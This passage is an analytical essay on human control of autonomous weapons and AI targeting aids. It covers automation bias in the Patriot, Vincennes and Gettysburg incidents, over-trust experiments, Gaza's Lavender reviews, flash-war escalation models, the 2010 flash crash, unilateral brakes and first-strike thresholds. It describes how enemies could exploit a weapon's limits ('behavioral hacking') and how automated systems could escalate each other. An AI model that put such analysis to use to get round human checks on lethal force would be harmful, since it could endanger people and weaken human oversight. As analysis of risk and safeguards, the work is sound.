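Someone aboard the Vincennes who believed the machine's altitude reading would have had better information than the captain, while someone at the Patriot battery could have saved the Tornado by disbelieving the machine. The advice to "keep a human in control" is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out when that human should defer to the machine.

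The Gettysburg shootdown of 2024 combined both problems. The crew did not know that their identification system was down, and a failed system is much harder to supervise when its operators think it is working. That system and the ship's data links had been failing for weeks, according to the investigation that Marine Corps Times describes. The crew also thought that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and they had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's group. The War Zone quotes the investigators' finding that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to the captain. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million fixing Aegis and started 15 training initiatives.

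Even people with no bias toward machines have a reason to defer to them. Suppose software classifies 95 percent of aircraft and missiles correctly, a hurried operator classifies 80 percent correctly, and their errors are independent. In every 100 cases, on average, only the software will be right in 19 and only the operator will be right in 4. Operators who learn from experience will notice that they are usually wrong when they disagree with the software, and they will stop objecting.

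Overall accuracy is the wrong measure, however, if the operator has only a veto:

| | Software alone | Software, with a human veto |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft attacked, out of 100 | 5 | 1 |
| Hostile missiles engaged, out of 100 | 95 | 76 |

The veto prevents four out of five mistaken attacks but lets 19 more missiles through. That trade-off would be terrible for a ship under fire but good for a drone hunting trucks that will still be there tomorrow. It also improves when friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by thousands to one, as they did over Iraq. This assumes that the operator judges independently, but automation bias undermines that independence.

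### Experiments on following a machine's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports a preregistered experiment on how knowledge of AI affects automation bias. The participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, who had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After they gave a first answer, some received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers varied how competent they said the analyst or system was. Participants could then change their answers.

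In one study, people with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too readily, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser also affected how much people relied on advice. The findings on experience suggest that a short course on an AI system could make a soldier's judgement worse by replacing caution with confidence. But the participants were members of the public working at screens, with no lives at stake and no long watch behind them, so the study shows how people tend to treat advice but is weak evidence of how often a trained crew would err.

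Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied simulated decisions to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one again without its mark and had to decide whether to fire a simulated drone's missile. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to not far above chance. The researchers had deliberately made the task uncertain, and taking advice is reasonable when one's memory is hazy, but participants had no evidence that the robot's advice was reliable.

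Both experiments used amateurs, but Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists, who classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 percent correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20 percent correctly and the most experienced 46 percent. Expertise helped a great deal, which supports Hawley's demand for longer training. Even so, wrong suggestions reduced the most experienced group's correct answers by nearly half, even though these doctors were not under fire.

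This evidence does not prove that people should override machines more often. A system that is usually right will improve the decisions of people who follow its advice, but experiments that plant wrong advice measure only the errors people make by trusting it. A fair test would also count the correct recommendations that people reject, though planners can rarely count either kind of error in wartime.

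### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known figure for how long people spend reviewing targets picked with AI comes from Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers to report in the Israeli-Palestinian *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, a program that rated Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the program was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases. Israel's military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

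Lavender is a decision aid, not an autonomous weapon. It proposed people as targets, other people approved them, and aircrews released ordinary bombs. The same is true of Maven Smart System in Iran. These cases are evidence about how people review large amounts of machine output, but not about whether anyone can supervise a weapon in flight.

If the officers' account is accurate, their check could have caught few mistakes. Confirming that a target is male exposes a mistake only when the program has marked a woman, so it would miss a civilian man whose phone or name resembles a militant's. The reviews did not have to be so quick, even with that many targets. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, it takes about 12,300 hours, which 26 officers working eight-hour shifts could finish in two months. An army could have assigned that many officers, although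 some of the people on the list would have moved in the meantime. The account rests on anonymous sources speaking to one publication, though several of them described the same practice.

ARI's account of the 2026 war in Iran doesn't give the review time per target, so reviewers may have had 20 seconds or 20 minutes. Readers can't infer the time from the targeting errors it mentions, because the Patriot and Vincennes incidents show that people can also make mistakes when they have more than enough time.

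### Control before or after activation

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that people should exercise their judgement earlier, because they supervise badly at the last moment. A person needs about half a second to react even when paying perfect attention, and stress and bias distort the decision that follows. She considers giving someone a few seconds to redirect a weapon by camera far from meaningful control. She would instead require "meaningful human certification" at two levels. A senior official would certify that the target is legitimate and under what conditions, and engineers would prove that the weapon identifies such targets better than people do in similar circumstances.

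In 2019 Cummings thought that Tomahawk missiles met this demanding standard against fixed, well-mapped targets, but that no weapon that used machine learning to find moving targets came close to meeting it. Computer vision has improved a great deal since then, but a developer would still have to show how the weapon performs in conditions nobody anticipated. Cummings wrote that engineers did not know how to test for that.

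In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) urges the Pentagon not to fixate on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. He argues that people are always in control of these weapons "by virtue of designing them, tasking them", and deciding when and where to use them. He wants trained and certified operators, and rules on which commanders may release which weapons. Planners would work through a checklist covering areas, target types and how long a weapon may go without human contact. He also proposes mandatory investigations after mistakes, with a shared database like the one the military keeps for aviation accidents.

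In the Tornado case, narrower criteria in the software or the missing identification code might have saved the aircraft without requiring the Patriot crew to do anything in the last minute before it fired. But the case also shows a weakness of relying on certification, which protects people only if somebody is willing to withhold it. According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and crew training did not cover the warnings. The crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained by the Army's own standard. After the 2006 test, the request to release the new software mostly left out the human errors that the test had revealed.

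Early judgement can also be wrong. Cummings herself describes how, in 1999, American planners mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for a Yugoslav supply depot and programmed a GPS-guided bomb with its coordinates. The planners were not in a hurry, and several layers of review failed to catch the error. The bomb worked as designed, hitting the embassy and killing three journalists.

Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp take the opposing view in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*. They expect armies to adopt autonomous weapons and accept that the law may allow it. But they argue that a commander who cannot control "or at least 'turn off'" a weapon cannot be held responsible if it goes astray, so armies should build in a way for people to take over.

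It is fair to hold an officer responsible for ordering an artillery shell fired at a village, even though nobody can turn the shell off, because the officer can foresee where it will land. Taken literally, the argument would excuse that officer. It is more convincing for a weapon that searches for hours, because its commander can't foresee everything it may find. An off switch partly makes up for what the commander could not know at launch. Deveraux's limits on area and time address the same problem by making the weapon's behaviour more predictable, like the shell's.

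A switch also doesn't make its holder responsible in any useful sense if that person has no reason to use it. The tactical director in 2003 had a switch. Jensen and Sharp recognise that people defer to machines and want armies to encourage overrides. They would also punish people for unjustified overrides that end badly, but spare those whose decision was reasonable at the time. An operator might not trust a board to see the difference. After the F/A-18 was shot down, one board wanted to reprimand a man for failing to abort. If operators can be blamed both for stopping a weapon and for not stopping it, following the machine's recommendation will often seem safest for their careers.

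Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, defends human judgement from experience. In 2009 he led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, and he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions in the reports might have helped, but that machines should not make the decision in close combat, where someone has to infer intent from context. This is an odd example to use in defence of human judgement, because a person made the final decision and got it wrong, much as the Patriot crews did. It is useful for the division of labour he proposes, in which software looks for reasons to doubt the reports instead of confirming them.

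The two camps are mostly considering different moments. For a weapon that reaches the point of no return seconds after choosing a target, the accidents support Cummings and Deveraux, since even attentive people with an abort control rarely caught the first mistake. But people can have longer to prevent the next one. Eleven days passed between the Tornado and F/A-18 shootdowns, long enough to take every battery out of automatic mode. The Gettysburg's crew had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

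## How opposing automated systems could escalate each other

None of the aircraft in those accidents fired back, but about a day after the Tornado shootdown, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the plane, and destroyed the radar. Nobody died, and *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) lists the incident as a near miss. The fighting stopped there, perhaps because the pilot and the battery were on the same side and had shared commanders who could sort out the mistake. Enemies would have no shared commander to do this, and if software on each side chose the response, the next shot might follow within seconds.

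### The flash war hypothesis

A "flash war" would be a conflict in which automated systems on opposing sides respond to each other so fast that fighting starts or escalates before either side's commanders understand what is happening. The name comes from the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered in just over half an hour. Scharre drew the comparison in his 2016 paper and used the term in Foreign Policy in 2018.

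*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes a hypothetical severe political crisis in which two adversaries have deployed swarms of drones close to each other. A side that waits too long may lose its drones before using them, so their software has to evade or counter-attack within a split second of any sign of attack. Some of those signs will be false, such as a glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket's flame, a sudden move by the other swarm, or a malfunction. Altmann and Sauer limit the argument to conflicts in which both sides have such weapons.

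Opposing automated systems could escalate each other even if neither side's rules are reckless. Suppose two swarms patrol a disputed boundary. Side A's drones turn towards any drone that comes within 1 km. Side B's drones jam anything that turns towards them. A's software treats jamming as the start of an attack and fires at the jammer. B's software fires at whatever has just fired. An officer could defend each of these four rules, but nobody has seen them all together. A gust of wind that pushes one drone over the line could set off all four in under half a minute.

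Scharre adds that copies of the same software make the same mistake, while people tend to make different ones. If a glint of sunlight fools one drone, it may fool every drone that sees it.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, nobody could ever train for, test or truly foresee what would happen between two opposing swarms. That is mostly right, because neither side will share its software with the other, though each can test its swarm against copies of itself and guesses about the enemy's. But unpredictability doesn't show that the fighting would escalate, since an unforeseen exchange could also end after two shots. The hypothesis also needs a reason why each response would tend to be larger than the one before.

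### A model of action and response

Suppose side A fires some munitions, side B answers with *b* times as many, and A answers those with *a* times as many. One round of this multiplies A's fire by

*g* = *a* × *b*

and *n* rounds multiply it by *g* to the power *n*. If A always answers with 1.5 times what it received and B with 0.8 times, *g* is 1.2. Let each round take 10 seconds, and let 5 minutes pass before people on either side act. That leaves time for 30 rounds, and by the end A is firing 1.2³⁰, or about 237, times as much as at the start. B sent fewer munitions than it received in every round, which slowed the growth but did not stop it.

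If B answered with only about 0.53 times what it received, *g* would be 0.8, and an exchange that A opened with ten munitions would fall below one munition per round in less than two minutes.

| *g* | After 5 minutes, with 1-minute rounds | After 5 minutes, with 10-second rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.33 times the opening fire | 0.001 times |
| 1 | No change | No change |
| 1.05 | 1.3 times | 4.3 times |
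| 1.2 | 2.5 times | 237 times |

If *g* is 1.2, making the rounds six times faster turns a modest increase into an enormous one, but if *g* is 0.8, it only ends the exchange sooner. In this model, speed worsens escalation only if the rules already tend toward it. In practice, speed might also raise *g*, because software that has half a second to classify each ambiguous movement may mistake more of them for attacks.

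Automated systems can escalate each other even when they act slowly, as two booksellers' pricing programs did on Amazon. In April 2011, as Altmann and Sauer recount, the programs drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook up to $23.7 million. Michael Eisen, a biologist who had noticed the listings, worked out the rules. Once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its own at about 1.27 times the first's, so the price rose by roughly 27 percent a day. Each rule makes sense for a seller who assumes the competitor is a person. The price could climb that high with only daily changes because nobody was checking it for weeks.

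An exchange of fire, unlike a rise in prices, is limited by each side's stock of weapons. If A opens with one munition and *g* is 1.2, it needs about 1,400 munitions to fire in all 30 rounds. If it has 200, it runs out in the 20th round, after 3 minutes and 20 seconds, and its largest salvo is about 32. The exchange also slows if B destroys A's launchers. For small forces, stock size may therefore matter more than the exact value of *g*.

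A shrinking exchange can still be serious. Before the exchange dies out, A fires a total of five times its opening salvo if *g* is 0.8, and 20 times if *g* is 0.95. People may die in an exchange that is stable under this model, even if the opening salvo was a response to a glint of sunlight.

The 5 minutes before people act is only a guess, and it could be too short. Scharre describes the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, in which the first failures and automatic responses took 13 seconds. The operators needed 8 minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed, and 2 hours and 20 minutes to discover that another had stuck open. Commanders have an advantage over those operators because they can order their own weapons to cease fire without knowing what started the exchange, but they would have to give that order while under attack.

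The model does not give a likely value for *g*. The factor is above 1 for a side that answers each attack with slightly more force than it received, hoping to deter the next one, or that overestimates the attack it received. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which leaders make their automated "red lines" stricter during negotiations to look tough, until one violation sets off a chain of excessive counterattacks and almost everyone dies. The scenario is speculative, but the motive is believable, and it comes from the leaders rather than the software.

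A ship that only shoots down incoming missiles has a factor close to zero, however fast it reacts, because destroying a missile gives the enemy nothing new to respond to. A feedback loop forms when the software also fires at whoever launched the missile. Altmann and Sauer note that some existing systems can automatically target the source of incoming fire.

### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American markets were already unusually volatile and buyers were becoming scarce. The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed what followed in a report that *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes at length.

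At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They then began trading contracts back and forth among themselves. According to the regulators, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading counted as volume, so the selling program sold faster.

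In the model, the selling program had a factor of 0.09. Its sales could trigger ever-larger sales only if each contract it sold led to more than about 11 contracts of trading over the next minute, because 0.09 × 11.1 is roughly 1. The traders' reselling raised that number. A crash didn't require either program's designers to intend one or to know how the other program worked.

The futures fell 5.1 percent in 13 minutes. By then the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the level at the start of the day. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes.

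The pause covered only the futures, and many individual shares kept falling. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 p.m. levels. Scharre writes that the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent within minutes, but that figure seems to include losses from earlier in the day.

People still disagree about the causes of the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause it but made it worse by selling aggressively as buyers disappeared. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with market manipulation, and he later pleaded guilty. He had placed large orders that he meant to cancel, misleading other traders' software about supply. An official at the futures regulator said the trader was "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance that contributed to the crash.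 In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Leys lists tricked weapons and runaway interactions between weapons as separate dangers. The crash may have involved both kinds of problem, and an enemy has much stronger reasons than a trader to trick software.

The regulators then extended the use of pauses with rules from June 2010 that required exchanges to stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within the previous five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

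Defense One (2015) took this response as a model for "human circuit breakers" on autonomous weapons. That is a slightly odd lesson to draw, because a rule that people had written in advance stopped trading at 2:45:28, without anyone making the decision at that moment. The market reopened five seconds later, before anyone could have worked out what had gone wrong. The crash is better evidence for automatic limits than for human supervision.

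### How well the comparison holds

The most serious difference between markets and war is that in war, as Scharre writes, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". An exchange can stop every trader at once, and all of them have accepted its rules. An army that pauses cannot be sure that its enemy will pause too.

Stock exchanges can also undo some trading errors. After the flash crash, they cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices. But nobody can undo a missile strike on a barracks, and the survivors' commanders may feel they have to retaliate even if they believe it was a malfunction.

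Other differences make war safer. A computer can sell shares in a fraction of a second, but a drone has to fly to its target. At 50 m/s, the diving speed used in earlier examples, it takes 10 seconds to cover 500 m and 100 seconds to cover 5 km. If the two sides are 5 km apart, only three rounds fit into 5 minutes, even if each round needs only one flight. A *g* of 1.2 then multiplies the exchange by about 1.7 instead of 237. Faster software barely changes that, because almost all of the time is flight time. The 10-second rounds in the model are realistic only for swarms that are very close together, or for responses such as jamming that travel at the speed of light.

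Software could also react to a launch before impact. Flight time would then no longer limit the speed of the exchange, and two sides 5 km apart could empty their launchers at each other before the first drone arrived. The swarms Altmann and Sauer describe would behave like this, because they react to signs of an attack rather than to damage. Whether distance protects anyone therefore depends on what triggers a response, and a force that waits for impact may lose the weapons it would have responded with.

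Cyberattacks reach their targets almost instantly. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre said he expected the fastest and most dangerous use of AI to be in cyberspace, while logistics would continue to slow physical war. But an attacker usually needs to have broken into a network before disrupting it. If neither side has prepared its access in advance, an automatic reply within ten seconds is hard, so cyber conflict may be slower than signal speeds suggest.

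Separate networks limit how far a clash can spread. In the 2010 flash crash, selling spread from futures to shares because traders who profit from price differences between markets bought the cheap futures and sold shares. Two drone units 100 km apart may have no such connection, in which case one cannot react to a clash involving the other. Armed forces are trying to connect their sensors and weapons because a unit fights better when it can see what its neighbours see, but the more they connect, the further a clash could spread.

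People also have to give orders between battles. Once a swarm has used its munitions, somebody has to load and launch the next one, and higher commanders usually have to decide whether to do so. A "flash battle" lasting a few minutes is therefore much easier to imagine than a whole war without human decisions. Leaders could still choose war after such a battle, because the software would have left them with burning ships and contradictory reports, and they might fear that waiting would let the enemy strike first.

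### Has it happened?

No publicly documented military case fits the hypothesis. The F-16 incident involved opposing systems and a fast response, but a pilot fired the missile and the exchange stopped after one attack. In 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported American missiles, but only one side's automated system was involved, and an officer rejected the warning.

*PRISM*, the journal of the US National Defense University, published a story by three officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), about a flash war. In the story, American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange in 2024 and afterwards cannot be sure what caused the conflict. Neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. A fictional story can't prove anything, but this one makes the fair point that leaders who still make every decision can lose track of events if their information and advice arrive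 too fast.

The lack of real cases is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the conditions for it have barely existed. In the Rodriguez interview, Scharre said that countries had rarely used the automatic modes of their air defences in combat, and that people still controlled most of Ukraine's drones remotely. He expected it to take several decades before swarms could fight each other without human direction. It may happen sooner, since self-guided attacks have spread quickly in Ukraine since then, but a drone that finishes its pilot's attack is still far from a swarm that responds to another swarm. Until two such forces face each other, the main evidence will come from analogies, models and wargames.

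### Brakes that one side can fit alone

In the model, either side can bring *g* below 1 without the other's agreement by lowering its own factor. If A answers every attack with 1.5 times what it received, B can end the growth by answering with less than two-thirds of what it receives. A fixed cap also stops exponential growth, though the exchange may continue. If B never fires more than five munitions in a round, A's software will never fire more than 7.5 in response.

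Limits on the rate of fire, the area and the number of engagements reduce how much the software can do before a person reviews the situation. Requiring human approval for a new class of target lets the software keep fighting but stops it from moving on its own from drones to, say, crewed ships. This is probably the most useful of these limits, because governments care much more about what kinds of targets an enemy attacks than about how many drones it shoots down. The basic model includes only the number of munitions, so it does not capture this difference.

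The obvious objection is that an enemy who learns about a limit can plan around it.

| Brake | Example | How an enemy could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of fire | Five return shots a minute | Attack from more launchers than five shots can hit |
| Area | No automatic fire beyond 10 km | Attack from 11 km away |
| Number of engagements | Twenty, after which a person has to renew permission | Use up the 20 with decoys before the real attack |
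| New class of target | Automatic fire at drones only | Attack with a crewed ship and jam the link needed for approval |

Scharre calls this kind of exploitation "behavioral hacking" because the enemy only has to predict what the software will do, not break into it. Competition also creates pressure to give machines more control. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work as saying in 2016, while he was still in office, that the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines" and would have to decide how to compete. Safeguards that slow a system down may seem harmless in peacetime but look like a handicap once the other side has none.

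The objection is very strong against limits on interception. A ship that stops shooting at missiles after the twentieth is likely to sink, and the limit would prevent little escalation, because shooting down missiles gives the enemy little reason to retaliate. The objection is weaker against limits on return fire. Suppose software may shoot down any number of incoming drones but needs a person's approval before attacking the trucks that launched them. Approval might take a minute, during which some of the trucks may escape or launch more drones. That delay is a real disadvantage, but most forces could survive it. The distinction between interception and return fire becomes less clear when the defender is running out of interceptors, because destroying the launchers may then be the only way to stop the attack.

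America's C-RAM, a gun system that protects bases from rockets and mortar shells, has both automatic and human checks on firing, even though it is defensive. As Scharre describes it, the software tracks friendly aircraft and blocks fire in the sectors around them. A person then checks that the target is a rocket or shell before authorising the gun to fire. Scharre compares that person to a circuit breaker, because every engagement needs a new decision and one mistake doesn't automatically lead to the next.

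If a weapon loses its link to its human operator, it follows its lost-link rule. Scharre describes one such rule, "fail-dangerous", under which an uncrewed vehicle attacks only targets a person has already approved but may use limited lethal force to defend itself. If two opposing fail-dangerous vehicles meet where both sides are jamming communications, each may shoot at the other in self-defence, and neither command can call its own vehicle off. Any limit on the number of shots would then have to be built into each vehicle.

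Automatic brakes will sometimes stop the wrong thing. Scharre notes that American exchanges triggered more than 1,000 circuit breakers on one day in August 2015. Markets can tolerate that many because a trader who has to wait five minutes usually loses little. A force under attack can lose a great deal in that time, so it would have to set its limits higher or make them much quicker to lift. Either change would allow more of a runaway exchange of fire.

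Keeping an engagement limit secret makes it harder to exploit, because an enemy who doesn't know whether the limit is 20 engagements or 60 can't plan an attack around it. But a secret limit restrains only the side that has it and doesn't reassure an opponent who fears an automatic counterattack. Agreements between states could address part of that problem, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests one on incidents between autonomous systems. A military acting alone could still announce the kinds of limits it uses, such as requiring a person's approval before software fires at a crewed ship, while keeping the numbers secret.

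## How speed and recallability change the incentive to attack first

An opponent who fears an automatic attack might attack first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1958) explained the danger with a story about a burglar. A man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Two governments that want peace could start a war in the same way.

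### Fear and false alarms

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960), which includes the burglar paper, uses a simple game to test whether such fear feeds on itself. In this game, worrying about the other side's worries either leaves the risk of war unchanged or makes war certain, rather than raising the risk gradually. Each side gets 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, 0 for a simultaneous attack and −0.5 for being taken by surprise. Each also has a known chance of attacking against its own interest, through madness or a mistake. If that chance is 20 percent on both sides, both do best to hold still, and thinking about the other's fears gives neither a new reason to attack. If it is 80 percent on one side, the other should attack in self-defence, and the first side, foreseeing this, should attack too.

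The incentive to attack first can again grow gradually when warning systems can be wrong. An alarm may miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for an aircraft, and on a fixed budget, making one error rarer makes the other more common. A government that becomes more afraid of a surprise attack will set its alarm to go off on weaker evidence. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so the other government has more to fear and a reason to adjust its own alarm. This feedback resembles the feedback between opposing swarms, but it can build up before anyone fires.

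Schelling calculated that two identical sides could be better off with no warning systems than if both had oversensitive ones. He also saw that they would struggle to agree on less sensitive settings, because a setting is a rule about how much evidence is enough to signal an attack, and an inspector cannot see that rule by looking at the equipment. Such an agreement would be at least as hard to verify for autonomous weapons, because an inspector can count the drones in a hangar without learning what would make them fire.

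### The price of waiting

Horowitz argued in "When Speed Kills", a 2019 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, that autonomous weapons could make this kind of fear worse. According to *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of his talk by the research institute GovAI, he concentrates on two features of these weapons, faster operations and less human control over battlefield choices. A force that fights at machine speed may win or lose sooner. In remarks that appear in *Risky Business*, from the Washington nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), he saw potentially a "large risk" to crisis stability from conventional autonomy, compared with "some risk" from more automation in early warning.

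His more recent article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how leaders might fear losing a conventional war so quickly that they never get to make a reasoned decision about what to do next. That fear could lead them to act on a warning alone, or to give subordinates advance authority to attack. It could have this effect even if it is mistaken, since leaders act on how fast they believe the enemy is.

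Drone swarms add to the pressure to attack first when their owners must use them or lose them. In *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare*, Johnson expects such situations to become more common between nuclear-armed powers.

### A threshold for striking first

A small calculation shows how much the price of waiting matters. Let *q* be the chance, in a leader's judgement, that the other side is about to attack. If it isn't, striking first starts a needless war that costs *C*. If it is, striking first avoids a loss of *A* compared with waiting to be hit. On average, then, striking first saves *qA* and costs (1 − *q*)*C*. It looks better than waiting when

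*qA* > (1 − *q*)*C*

which rearranges to

*q* > *C* / (*C* + *A*)

In a footnote, Schelling gives the same rule as odds. If *C* is 60 and *A* is 20, the leader should strike first only if an enemy attack seems more than 75 percent likely. If faster weapons raise *A* to 60, the threshold falls to 50 percent. A leader who puts the chance at 60 percent would wait in the first case and attack in the second, on the same evidence about the enemy. An enemy who understands this has a much better reason to attack as well.

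War is usually harder to start than these numbers imply. Leaders rarely believe that an attack is 50 percent likely, and a needless war between major powers would do far more than three times the harm a first strike could prevent. With *C* at 600, raising *A* from 20 to 60 lowers the threshold only from 97 to 91 percent. Pre-emptive wars have also been rare. The political scientist Dan Reiter found in 1995 that only three wars between states since 1816 had begun as pre-emptive attacks, one of them Israel's war with its neighbours in 1967.

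The argument is stronger for the first shots of a skirmish. An officer may see little harm in shooting down a few drones by mistake. With *C* at 6 and *A* at 20, the threshold is 23 percent. Speed is therefore more likely to cause a hasty attack on a swarm than a hasty decision to go to war, although the skirmish could raise everyone's estimate of *q* when they make that larger decision.

### Adding recall

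Now suppose that commanders can cancel a mistaken attack with probability *r*. A mistaken launch then leads to a needless war only some of the time, and its expected cost falls from *C* to (1 − *r*)*C*. With *C* at 60, the thresholds are as follows:

| Loss avoided by striking first (*A*) | No recall | Recall works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Recall stops some mistaken attacks, but it also makes leaders more willing to launch early. Whether it leads to fewer needless wars depends on how many more mistaken launches it causes. Suppose a leader without recall launches when the estimated chance of an enemy attack exceeds 75 percent, and a leader with recall launches when it exceeds 60 percent but cancels half of the mistaken attacks. In 100 crises where the other side does not intend to attack, frightening evidence pushes the estimate above 75 percent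 in four, so without recall there are four needless wars. If the estimate exceeds 60 percent in six of the crises, recall reduces the number of wars to three. If it exceeds 60 percent in ten, recall raises the number to five.

A faster weapon also gives its owner less time to discover a mistake and recall the weapon, so *r* tends to fall as *A* rises. In the table, a fast weapon that can't be recalled is less tempting to launch than an equally fast one with a working recall (0.50 against 0.33), but launching it by mistake can't be undone.

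### Assumptions that could reverse the result

The calculation assumes that cancelling an attack causes no loss. In practice, a force that turns round has used fuel, shown the enemy its routes and frightened people. If each cancelled attack causes a loss of 20, the threshold with recall is about 0.67 instead of 0.60. If cancelling caused a greater loss than the needless war itself, no leader would cancel, and recall would make no difference. That could happen, because stopping can be dangerous. In a passage from *Arms and Influence* that appears in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026), Schelling describes the European mobilisations of 1914 as hard to stop and, worse, "dangerous to stop". An army that halted halfway risked facing an enemy that had kept mobilising.

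Recall also has to cancel the right attacks. Suppose it stops half of the mistaken ones but also 70 percent of the justified ones, perhaps because the enemy can imitate the recall order or pretend to back down. The benefit of striking first then shrinks from 20 to 6, and the threshold rises to 0.83. This is above the 0.75 for a weapon with no recall, so the earlier result is reversed and recall gives a leader more reason to wait. If recall stops both kinds of attack equally often, the threshold doesn't change. Recall therefore tempts a commander to launch early only if the commander expects to receive information after launch that helps distinguish mistaken attacks from justified ones.

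The result can also reverse for the better if launching a force does not commit it to attack. When drones take off on a warning and circle over their own territory, the enemy can no longer destroy them on the airfield. If this cuts the loss from waiting from 20 to 5, the threshold for going on to attack is 0.86, even if recall works half the time. The leader is then more willing to launch the drones but less willing to attack with them.

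That depends on how the enemy interprets the launch. The basic calculation treats *q* as fixed, but an enemy who sees hundreds of drones take off may conclude that an attack has begun and respond before anyone can recall them. If this happens in half the cases where recall would otherwise have worked, the real value of *r* is 0.25, and the threshold should be about 0.69. A leader who overlooks the enemy's reaction will use 0.60 and launch too soon. This seems the most likely mistake, because leaders know they intend to turn back, but the enemy can't see that intention on radar.

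### Showing resolve with a way back

Governments often want an opponent to see a launch. Sending ships or aircraft towards the opponent costs money and puts them in some danger, so it is more convincing than a speech, and leaders can still withdraw them if the opponent gives way or the crisis looks too dangerous. But the opponent also knows the force can be withdrawn, and if a government loses little by withdrawing it, sending it does not prove much.

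Schelling is best known for the opposite method, in which negotiators gain strength by giving up a choice. Someone who visibly cannot receive messages cannot be talked out of a position, so the other party has to adjust. A weapon with no recall channel can work in the same way, but only if the other side sees the commitment before making its own. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by post who each send a binding final offer before the other's arrives, which commits them to incompatible demands. Two navies would be in much the same position if they sent submersibles they could not contact into the same strait in the same week.

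The opponent also needs a way to escape the harm. A missile on its way to a city gives that city's government no reason to make concessions if nobody can stop it. A patrol that will sink any warship entering a certain area gives the opponent a reason to stay out. Schelling also describes threats that "leave something to chance", in which a country deliberately starts a process that may get out of control and that only the opponent's compliance will end. His extreme example is a box with a roulette wheel inside that might start a total war on any given day. Such a threat makes sense only if the daily risk is small, because the country making it shares the danger until the opponent complies.

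Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, applies these ideas to a scenario in which robots replace American troops in South Korea. To convince South Korea that the United States would fight, American commanders could program the robots to attack if enough North Korean soldiers crossed the border, and to cut off contact with the commanders at that moment. Leys points out that a computer glitch or a large military exercise could then start a war.

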